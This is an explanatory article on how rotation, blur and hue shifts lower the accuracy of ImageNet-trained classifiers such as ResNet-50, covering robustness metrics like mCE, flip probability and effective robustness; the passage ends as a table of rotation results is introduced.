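# How rotation, blur and hue shifts reduce the accuracy of pre-trained image classifiers

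## What a pre-trained image classifier is and what counts as a domain shift

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (weights) that training sets from labelled examples. A pre-trained model has already been trained on a large dataset, and other people use it as it is or adapt it to their own task. These models do well on photographs like the ones they learned from, but their accuracy falls when the same photographs are rotated, blurred or shifted in colour, often on images that a person could still name easily. Researchers treat these changes as a domain shift, a difference between the distribution of images in training and the distribution at test time.

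Much of the evidence concerns convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard example is ResNet-50, from a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It is old for the field but still in use. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a paper on adapting models to shifted images, tests its method on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another.

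### One photograph through a ResNet-50

The network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a photograph has to be prepared before the network can process it. The usual steps, given in the documentation for *resnet50* in PyTorch (a software library that distributes trained networks), are to resize the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, cut a 224-pixel square from the centre, rescale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and normalise each colour channel. A photograph of a dog that is 500 pixels wide and 375 high shrinks to 341 by 256. The crop keeps about 57 per cent of the resized image and would cut off a tail near the edge.

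Channel normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, separately for red, green and blue. The means are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, all taken from ImageNet. A pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), becomes roughly (2.25, −2.04, −1.80). According to PyTorch, the correct preprocessing varies between model families and even between versions of the weights, and getting it wrong can hurt results. Errors caused by incorrect resizing can therefore be mistaken for a weakness in the model.

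The next step is convolution, in which a layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums, called a feature map, has high values where the local pattern resembles the filter. ResNet-50 starts with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and moves them two pixels at a time, which turns the 224-by-224 image into maps of 112 by 112. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, again in steps of two, which shrinks the maps to 56 by 56.

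Sixteen blocks of three convolutions each follow, which together with the first convolution and the final layer make up the 50 layers in the network's name. Over these blocks the feature maps shrink from 56 pixels on a side to 7, while their number grows from 256 to 2,048. Each block adds its input to the output of its convolutions, y = F(x) + x, and this shortcut makes the depth usable. He and colleagues found that without shortcuts a 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.54 against 27.94 per cent), but with them it made fewer (25.03 against 27.88 per cent).

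After every convolution the network applies batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy proposed in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training. For a response x of one feature, the layer computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that feature, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the layer uses fixed values averaged over many training batches, so that the output for one image does not depend on its neighbours in the batch.

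Those stored values describe the training photographs, so they may not fit blurred ones. Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and blur halves all its responses. The normalised values (before γ and β) now centre on −0.5 instead of 0, with half the usual spread. The later layers were not trained on values distributed this way.

The ReLU function then sets negative values to zero. At the end of the network, average pooling reduces each of the 2,048 maps to a single number, and the last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of these numbers, one score per class. A softmax turns the scores into positive values that add up to one. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and top-1 accuracy is the share of images predicted correctly. Clean accuracy is top-1 accuracy on the untransformed test images.

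### Training on ImageNet, and why people reuse the result

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built the dataset. They searched Flickr and other search engines for each class name in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm that each picture contained the object. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, with 50 per class. The 1,000 classes include 120 dog breeds.

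Most ImageNet labels are correct, but estimates of the error rate differ. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) report a higher error rate and estimate that 15 to 21 per cent of validation images show objects from several classes. Where earlier relabelling studies agreed with one another about a validation image, the original label was right in nearly 94 per cent of cases. Part of the gap probably arises because the workers who labelled the images only had to say whether a named object was present, and had no alternative labels to choose from. The errors have a limited effect on measured accuracy loss, since the same wrong labels count against the model before and after the transformation.

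Each training step passes a batch of 256 images through the network, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Kaiming He and colleagues ran up to 600,000 steps, about 120 passes through the dataset. The images differ on each pass because of data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the training images. The procedure rescales each photograph at random so that its shorter side measures between 256 and 480 pixels, cuts out a random 224-pixel square, sometimes mirrors it left to right, and applies a standard colour alteration. A ResNet-50 has therefore learned from dogs facing both ways, off-centre, large and small. The procedure doesn't add rotation or blur, so the network encounters them only if the original photographs were tilted or out of focus.

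Training recipes have changed since. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50, each with 25.6 million parameters. One reproduces the simple original recipe and reaches 76.13 per cent top-1 accuracy, while the other uses a newer recipe and reaches 80.858 per cent. A figure for how much accuracy ResNet-50 loses under rotation therefore means little unless the reader knows which weights were tested.

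People reuse pre-trained weights because the features carry over to other tasks, and because few people have a million labelled images. They usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, typically after replacing the final layer to fit the new classes. A variant that needs less computation freezes all the old weights and trains only the new last layer. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) does this with a ResNet-18, a smaller model in the same family, and 30 labelled images, and gets 98.1 per cent test accuracy. The same procedure on top of a small network trained on a toy task gets 69.5 per cent. The book notes that this comparison favours ImageNet, whose classes already include cats and several kinds of vehicle, which also appear in the new task. The benefit is less certain for images that differ more from ordinary photographs. *A Transfer Learning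 Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an ImageNet model does not by itself give good results on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound.

Reusing a pre-trained model also carries over its weaknesses. If rotating an image changes the features from the frozen layers, the new last layer receives the changed features, whatever its task.

### Domain shift, and when a transformed image keeps its label

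Write X for an image and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of meeting a certain image together with a certain label. Domain shift means that this distribution differs between training and testing:

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y)

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues call the problem dataset shift. They add the condition that the model gets no data from the test environment to adapt with, which separates the problem from fine-tuning.

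The joint distribution of images and labels factors as P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) describes which images turn up and P(Y | X) is the rule that assigns labels to them. In covariate shift, only P(X) changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then shown cartoons, in which a cat should still be labeled a cat. In concept shift, the labeling rule changes while the distribution of images stays the same. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, but Kisel and colleagues note that the two words, which once meant different things, are now interchangeable. Annotators today might well label the same pictures differently.

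Label shift is defined using the other factorisation, P(Y) · P(X | Y), which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives alongside the first. The class frequencies, P(Y), change, while the distribution of images within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. An example would be using an ImageNet model to sort photographs from a dog shelter.

Real shifts are rarely this pure, and ImageNet itself contains one. Kisel and colleagues found that the training images for "canoe" mainly show canoes, along with many kayaks and other boats, while the validation images all show kayaks, so even clean accuracy is measured under a little domain shift.

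Rotation, blur and hue changes are covariate shifts as long as they don't change an image's correct label. Testers treat them as label-preserving transformations, applying the same kind of change to every test image and keeping the original labels. A classifier that had fully learned the labelling rule would lose no accuracy, so the whole drop can be attributed to the model. If the change does alter the correct label, a flaw in the test is wrongly attributed to the model.

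A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) therefore calls large rotations unsafe for house-number images, but it reports that rotations of 1 to 30 degrees help in most classification tasks.

Blur removes fine detail first, and small text consists almost entirely of fine detail. *Compensation for Blur Requires Increase in Field of View and Viewing Time* (Kwon, Liu and Chien, 2016) summarises earlier studies which found that recognising a letter depends on detail at about one to three cycles per letter, where a cycle is one alternation of light and dark. If a letter is eight pixels wide, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of four pixels leaves less than 1 per cent of the contrast at one cycle per letter, and nobody can read the word. The same blur hardly affects the outline of a dog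 that fills the frame. How well blur preserves an image's label therefore depends on the size of the object as well as the strength of the filter.

The correct label depends on colour for some flowers, but not for cars. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of monkshood, whose purple-blue colour helps to distinguish it from snapdragon. A large enough hue shift removes that evidence or makes the flower look like the wrong species.

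### Invariance and equivariance

Two properties describe how a network could cope with a transformation T. A classifier f is invariant to T if the output stays the same when the input changes:

f(T(x)) = f(x)

A layer Φ is equivariant to T if its features change in a predictable, matching way:

Φ(T(x)) = T′(Φ(x))

Here T′ is the corresponding change to the features, which need not be the same operation as T. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, note that invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the features unchanged. They prefer equivariance inside a network because features that do not depend on position cannot show whether an object's parts are arranged correctly.

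Making a model's features invariant to a change in the image can lose useful information. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured this loss on MoCo, a method that learns features without labels by pulling together differently augmented copies of the same image. When they added rotations by multiples of 90 degrees to the augmentations, the accuracy of a simple classifier on top of the features fell from 61.1 to 43.3 per cent at telling which way up an image was, and from 81.0 to 79.4 per cent at naming objects in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Which invariances help depends on the classes. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives flowers as a case where invariance to colour hurts and invariance to rotation helps, whereas random colour changes may help with most ImageNet categories.

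Convolution is equivariant to translation, as an example with one row of pixels shows. The filter (−1, +1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour.

- The row 0 0 5 5 0 0 0 gives 0 5 0 −5 0 0.
- The same row moved one pixel to the right, 0 0 0 5 5 0 0, gives 0 0 5 0 −5 0.

The output also moves one pixel to the right, because the layer uses the same weights at every position. In a real network, effects at the image border and layers that move in steps of two make the match approximate. ResNet-50 reduces 224 pixels to 7, a factor of 32, so its last feature maps shift exactly with the image only when the image moves by a multiple of 32 pixels.

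The operation doesn't guarantee the same for rotation. If every row of a 3-by-3 image is 0 0 5, the filter outputs 0 5 for each row, which marks a vertical edge. Rotating the image by 90 degrees puts two rows of zeros above a row of fives. The differences along every row are then zero, so the edge disappears from the feature map, whereas a rotated copy of the old output would contain a line of fives. A hue shift can also remove a filter's response. A filter that computes red minus green outputs 150 for a reddish pixel (200, 50, 50). A hue shift of 120 degrees changes the pixel to (50, 200, 50), so the filter outputs −150, which the ReLU turns into zero.

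A network can still learn some equivariance that its design does not guarantee. Cohen and Welling note that if training produces rotated copies of the same filter, the feature maps are equivariant as a set, even though no single map is. They cite evidence that AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, learned features equivariant to flips, scaling and rotation without being designed to. Other designs build in equivariance to rotation or hue.

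### Where the shifted test images come from

Rotating, blurring or recolouring existing test images by a set amount is a fixed synthetic test. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 corruptions at five strengths each. Such tests are exact and repeatable, and each transformed image can be compared with its original. Other tests use newly collected photographs, which differ from the original test images in ways nobody can fully list. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built a new test set by closely following the original collection procedure. Every model was less accurate on it, though the models' ranking barely changed. In adversarial tests, an algorithm uses the network's gradients to find a tiny change to the pixels that produces a wrong answer. ImageNet-A also targets model failures, but does so by keeping only unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.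 Results from one type of test may not hold for another. Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) and found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness on new photographs.

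## How the loss of accuracy is measured

In the simplest test, researchers apply one transformation at a fixed strength to a set of labelled images and count how many predictions are still correct. They repeat the test at increasing severities, such as rotations of 5, 10 and 15 degrees, and plot accuracy against severity to get a severity curve. The network's weights stay the same throughout.

Rotating the ImageNet validation images by 25 degrees lowers the top-1 accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.13 to 69.40 per cent. This loss can be reported as a drop of 6.73 percentage points or as the share of clean accuracy the model keeps, which is 69.40/76.13, or 91 per cent. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) use this share as their robustness score in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. The loss can also be reported as a rise in errors, from 23.87 to 30.60 per cent of the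 images, a relative increase of 28 per cent.

These measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 60 to 50 per cent and model B's from 90 to 81. Model B loses fewer points (9 against 10) and keeps a larger share of its original accuracy (90 against 83 per cent), but its error rate nearly doubles, while model A's rises by a quarter. A paper that reports only one of these measures should at least include the accuracy on the unaltered images, so that readers can calculate the others.

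### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample, so every accuracy has a standard error. For accuracy p on n images it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.19 points at an accuracy of 76.13 per cent and 0.21 points at 69.40 per cent. The drop of 6.73 points is far larger than either error, but a gap of 0.1 points between two models is weak evidence that one is better. For a single class with 50 images, the standard error is about 6 points, so showing that rotation reduces accuracy more for one dog breed than another requires a very large difference or more photographs.

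If the clean and rotated accuracies came from two separate sets of photographs, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.28 points. In practice the same photographs appear in both conditions, and most of them get the same verdict twice. Easy images stay right, hard ones stay wrong, and neither group adds anything to the difference. Let b be the share of images that go from right to wrong and c the share that go from wrong to right. The drop is then b − c, with a standard error of

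√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If b is 10 per cent and c is 3.27 per cent, the standard error is 0.16 points instead of 0.28. This reduction matters most in small tests. With 1,000 images, the standard error falls from about 2 points to 1.1.

Pairing also reveals changes that cancel out in the average. In the example just given, the outcome changes for more than 13 per cent of the images, although accuracy falls by less than 7 points. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern for models that process both images and text. As severity rose, damage to originally correct predictions grew, but some originally wrong predictions also moved toward the correct answer. The paper interprets these gains as instability, which seems right, since heavy blur adds no information about what a photograph shows.

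The same design can show where in a network the loss of accuracy arises. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) passed a clean and a corrupted version of each image through a frozen model. Their models compute image features with CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, then score a list of human-readable concepts before choosing a class. At the highest severity, the CLIP features kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.59 to their clean versions (1 would mean no change in direction), yet the top-ranked concept changed in 82 to 91 per cent of ImageNet images. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the concept scores changed so much more than the features they were computed from.

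### ImageNet-C and its error scores

If research groups choose their own transformations, they can pick the ones their methods handle well. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore published a fixed set. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation set at five severities each, which makes 75 altered copies. Three types are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are classed as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are classed as digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

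None of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C is a rotation or a hue shift. The closest to a hue shift is "saturate", which makes colours more or less intense and is one of four extra types provided for tuning a method before the main test. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore direct evidence of robustness to blur, but little evidence of robustness to rotation or hue shifts.

The rules allow training on almost anything except the test corruptions themselves. To score a model, write E(s, c) for its top-1 error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error divides the model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network:

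CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values. Both usually appear as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Relative CE first subtracts the clean error at every severity:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The two scores can differ widely, as they do for JPEG compression. AlexNet's error averages 60.7 per cent over the five JPEG severities. ResNet-50 has a CE of 77, so its error averages about 46.7 per cent, and by that measure it is clearly better. But ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9 per cent and AlexNet's is 43.5, so compression adds about 22.8 points to ResNet-50's error and only 17.2 to AlexNet's, which gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of 132. Over all 15 types, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness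 itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from generally higher accuracy.

Corruption error (CE) adds up a model's errors at five severities, so it does not show how errors change with severity. A model with error rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent gets the same CE as one with 50 per cent throughout. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions unequal weight. AlexNet's average error rate is 88.6 per cent on Gaussian noise and 56.5 per cent on brightness, so one extra percentage point of average error adds 1.1 points to a model's CE for noise and 1.8 points to its CE for brightness.

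The mCE mixes robustness with clean accuracy. It also averages gains and losses across the 15 corruption types, so only the separate CE values can show where a model improved and where it got worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a denoising filter in front of a ResNet-50, its mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They attribute the rise to the filter also smoothing away fine detail in images that had no noise, which outweighed the benefit on noisy ones.

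Relative mCE can make a poor classifier look robust, because its accuracy can't fall much further. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative CE is about zero, the same as that of a classifier that loses no accuracy. The score is also unstable for corruptions that reduce AlexNet's accuracy only slightly. On JPEG images, for example, the small network SqueezeNet has a CE of 134 but a relative CE of 229.

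### ImageNet-P and flip probability

The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay stable under very small changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a sequence of more than 30 frames from each validation image for each of ten perturbations, including rotation. In a rotation sequence, the picture turns slightly from one frame to the next, so neighbouring frames look almost identical.

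The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For m sequences of n frames each,

FP = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)] / (m(n − 1))

where xᵢ,ⱼ is frame j of sequence i, j runs from 2 to n, and the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. (In the noise sequences, where the frames have no natural order, the comparison is with the clean first frame.) AlexNet changes its prediction at 13.10 per cent of the rotation steps. ResNet-50 does so 52 per cent as often, or at about 6.8 per cent of steps, which works out at roughly two changes of answer over 30 steps.

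The formula compares two predictions without using the correct label, so anyone can compute a flip probability on unlabelled photographs, such as those from a camera already in use. For the same reason, it does not measure whether the predictions are correct. A model that predicts "goldfish" for every image has a flip probability of zero, and a change from a wrong class to the right one counts the same as the reverse.

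Comparing neighbouring frames can also understate a lasting change. If a model changes its prediction at frame 10 and keeps the new one through frame 30, it has flipped once but disagrees with its original prediction in 21 frames. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the share of altered images that get the same prediction as their originals, which also requires no labels and would count all 21 disagreements.

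A network that is more accurate on corrupted images doesn't always make more stable predictions. ResNet-18 has a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than VGG-19 on ImageNet-C (84.7 against 88.9), but its predictions flip more often on rotation sequences, at 66 per cent of AlexNet's rate against 54 per cent for VGG-19.

### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

A model may score well on transformed images only because it is a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent and another whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76. The second is still more accurate on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 percentage points and the first only 5. To decide which is more robust, we need to know how much accuracy models usually lose when they start from 80 or 90 per cent on unshifted images.

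*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its clean accuracy. For many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line. Among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set described earlier, the line explains 99.6 per cent of the variation. Changing the training set size, training length or settings moved models along the line but hardly ever off it.

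The line is straightest after a probit transform of both axes. This replaces each accuracy with the value that has that share of a standard normal distribution below it, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100 per cent, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

Effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, is a model's distance above the line:

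ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_clean(f))

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus β, the accuracy predicted from its score on clean images. The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary models trained without any special robustness method. Suppose the line predicts 68 per cent for one model and 80 per cent for another, and they actually score 75 and 76 per cent on the shifted images. The first then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second of −4.

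Positive effective robustness isn't always useful, because a method can raise a model above the line by making it less accurate on clean images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method. The two measures can have opposite signs. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models (networks trained on images altered to fool them) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so on average they were less accurate on those frames than the ordinary models.

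For some synthetic shifts there is hardly a line to measure from. Miller and colleagues fitted one for each corruption in ImageNet-C and in CIFAR-10-C, which applies similar corruptions to CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. These are some of the R² values they found for neural networks:

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Saturate | 0.97 | 0.90 |
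| Fog | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Glass blur | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.85 |

On CIFAR-10-C, a model's clean accuracy does not predict its accuracy under Gaussian noise. Miller and colleagues suspected that the cause was the covariance of the data, which describes how pixel values vary together. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, but Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. Using a simplified mathematical model, they showed that the two accuracies fall on a line if the shift only rescales the covariance, but that the line can disappear if the shift changes the covariance's structure. They then tested a wider range of classifiers with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Blur also changes the covariance, because it removes fine variation and keeps coarse variation, which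 may explain its poor fit on CIFAR-10-C. This does not explain the better fits on ImageNet-C, which Miller and colleagues leave as an open question.

Their plots don't include rotation or hue, so reporting effective robustness for those shifts requires first evaluating a few dozen ordinary models to check that their clean and shifted accuracies fall on a line. The line can also depend on which models are chosen. Models pre-trained on ImageNet fell on the same line as models trained from scratch when both were tested on CIFAR-10, but on a different line when tested on wildlife photographs from camera traps. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data, combined with features irrelevant to the label, can reverse the relation, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse on shifted data.

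Where the linear relation between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the shifted images holds, it can help to estimate the latter without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares this line with a second line, for how often pairs of models agree. Agreement can be measured from the models' predictions alone, so the shifted images don't need to be labelled.

### How a measurement can mislead

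The same severity level can be much harder for one type of distortion than for another. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their levels with standard measures of image quality, but at severity 5 their three models still had an accuracy of only 5 to 9 per cent on ImageNet under Gaussian noise, compared with 47 to 54 per cent when patches of the image were masked. These results don't show that networks are more sensitive to noise than to masking, because a different choice of levels could reverse the order.

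The same filter setting can affect photographs differently. Shen and colleagues point out that brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright image but easier to see in a dark one. They replaced preset values with a scale of visible change from 0 (the original) to 1 (no visual information left), computed for each image using a quality measure called Visual Information Fidelity. A model's score is the area under its accuracy curve over the whole range. They found that ImageNet-C covers only a limited part of this range for some corruptions.

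Their scale works for blur and for changes to hue and saturation, but not for geometric changes such as rotation, so it can't be used to find the blur that is as strong as a 25-degree turn. Rotation and hue are also measured as angles on a circle, so a rotation of 350 degrees is the same as a mild one of 10 degrees in the other direction. A scale on which a larger angle always counts as a stronger change therefore does not fit them.

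**Overlapping corruptions.** Three noises and four blurs make up almost half of ImageNet-C. If a model that resists one blur tends to resist the others, the average counts much the same ability several times. To measure the overlap between two corruptions, c1 and c2, Laugros and colleagues trained three copies of a network, one on clean images only, one with c1 added to half of its training images, and one with c2 added to half. They then measured how much training on one corruption helped with the other. Suppose that under c2 the clean-trained copy keeps 50 per cent of its accuracy, the copy trained on c2 keeps 90, and the copy trained on c1 keeps 70. Training on c1 gained 20 points and training on c2 gained 40, a ratio of 0.5. The overlapping score averages this ratio and the matching one for c1, with negative results set to zero.

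On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially. This overlap affects which methods score well. When Laugros and colleagues tested the data augmentation method DeepAugment on a ResNet-50, it lowered the average CE by 22 points on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but by only 10 on the remaining seven corruptions. They also devised two corruptions that overlapped with none in ImageNet-C. One adds a single-coloured border, and the other places a single-coloured square over part of the image. DeepAugment raised the CE from 53 to 60 for the border and from 63 to 72 for the square. The border result may be relevant to rotation, which often leaves blank corners.

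The effect of a blur or rotation depends on whether it is applied before or after the image is resized and cropped. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels is strong on a 224-pixel image. Applied to a photograph 3,000 pixels high, it shrinks to about a third of a pixel when the image is resized to 256, and barely changes the network's input. Rotating the cropped square leaves its corners blank, whereas rotating the full photograph before the central crop fills more of them with real scenery. A hue shift works on each pixel separately, so resizing before or after it makes little difference, but it has to come before channel normalisation.

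File formats cause a smaller discrepancy. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every corruption includes a little compression, and Taori and colleagues note that this makes the saved versions differ from corruptions computed in memory. Image size matters more. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that results on 32-by-32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones, which is a reason for caution with the many studies that use only CIFAR-10.

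At high severities, the object may no longer be visible, in which case a wrong answer does not show a weakness in the model. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues limited the highest severity so that accuracy fell clearly but stayed above chance. Testing people on the same images is a more direct check. Shen and colleagues showed 7,718 participants each picture for 200 milliseconds and had them choose among 16 broad categories. No model matched human accuracy and consistency over the full range of visible change, and the gap was larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested.

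People given more than a fifth of a second would probably do better, so the human curve is a low estimate of what remains visible. However, recognising a blurred shape as a dog is much easier than naming its breed, which ImageNet classification requires.

Which of two models is more accurate can depend on the severity at which they are tested. Suppose one model scores 80, 74 and 30 per cent at low, medium and high severity, and another scores 76, 72 and 50. The first is two points better at medium severity, but the second is twenty points better at high severity. Which difference matters more depends on how often each severity occurs in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions weighted by their real-world frequency, although ImageNet-C gives them all equal weight. For a factory camera that is never more than 5 degrees off level, only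 the accuracy at rotations of up to 5 degrees matters.

### Testing two transformations together

A photograph from a moving phone may be both tilted and blurred. To find out whether the combination reduces accuracy by more than the two separate losses added together, a tester measures accuracy on the same images in four conditions: clean (A₀), rotated only (A_r), blurred only (A_b), and both (A_rb). The simplest prediction for A_rb adds the two losses, which gives A_r + A_b − A₀. If accuracy is 76 per cent on clean images, 69 per cent on rotated ones and 60 per cent on blurred ones, the losses are 7 and 16 points, and the predicted accuracy for both is 53 per cent.

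Adding fails for large losses. If the single transformations leave 30 and 40 per cent, the prediction is −6, which is impossible. Multiplying the shares that the model keeps avoids this:

predicted A_rb = A₀ · (A_r / A₀) · (A_b / A₀)

In the first example, the multiplicative formula gives a predicted accuracy of 54.5 per cent, so a measured accuracy of 45 per cent would mean an extra loss of 9.5 points. A measured accuracy of 54 per cent would be above the additive prediction but below the multiplicative one, so the tester should choose the formula before seeing the result. To estimate the margin of error, the tester can draw many random samples of the images with replacement, keeping each image's four outcomes together, and recompute the difference between measured and predicted accuracy for each sample.

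*Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022) also varies the order of perturbations, with CIFAR-10 images that are rotated before noise is added and images that are rotated afterward. The order changes the resulting image because rotating by 30 degrees requires interpolating between pixels, which smooths any noise already there. Order also matters for motion blur, because a later rotation changes the direction of the streaks.

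In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions, including Gaussian blur and rotation by 90 degrees. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations of two to six of these corruptions. The images were handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 objects and faces. On images with a single corruption, the networks were nearly as accurate as a network trained and tested on clean images. Accuracy fell with each added corruption, and with five or six it was rarely above chance.

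Since each corruption alone barely reduced these networks' accuracy, both formulas predict almost no loss for a pair, yet no pair reached the accuracy on clean images. Lost information can't explain this for some pairs, such as colour inversion with a 90-degree rotation, because both changes are fully reversible. However, these networks had been trained on each corruption on its own, whereas an off-the-shelf ImageNet model loses accuracy under rotation alone and under blur alone. It may misclassify largely the same images in both cases, and the combined loss would then be smaller than predicted.

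## How rotation lowers accuracy and what restores it

A rotation by an angle θ about the centre of an image moves the pixel at (u, v) to (u′, v′), where

u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ

v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ

The coefficients form the rotation matrix, whose rows are (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). The new positions rarely fall on whole pixels, so for each output pixel, software uses the matrix for −θ to find the matching point in the original image, then blends the pixels around it. Bilinear interpolation blends the four nearest pixels, giving more weight to closer ones. In a 25-degree rotation, the output pixel at (10, 0) comes from the point (9.06, −4.23). Its value is the sum of 73 per cent of the pixel at (9, −4), 21 per cent of (9, −5), 5 per cent of (10, −4) and 1 per cent of (10, −5).

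This blending slightly blurs the image. At a point midway between four pixels, it averages them equally, which would turn a one-pixel checkerboard into uniform grey.

A square picture that turns inside a frame of its own size also leaves the corners of the frame empty. For angles from 0 to 90 degrees, the empty share of the frame is

1 − tan(θ/2) − tan(45° − θ/2)

When a square image is rotated 45 degrees, the part still inside the frame is a regular octagon that covers 2(√2 − 1), or 82.8 per cent, of the frame. The remaining area, about 17 per cent, is blank, and an equal share of the image is cut off.

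Rotating a test image changes its orientation, but can also blur it and leave its corners empty. Rotating a square image by 90 degrees changes only its orientation, because every pixel lands exactly on the grid and no corner is left empty. Any loss of accuracy at 90 degrees is therefore due to orientation alone.

### Measured losses on ImageNet

The most complete set of figures comes from *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022). Maheshwari tested ResNet-50, the deeper ResNet-152 and two vision transformers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, rotated by five angles in each direction. The models used their published ImageNet weights without further training. The table gives top-1 accuracy for clockwise rotations and the share of the frame left blank, calculated with the formula above.

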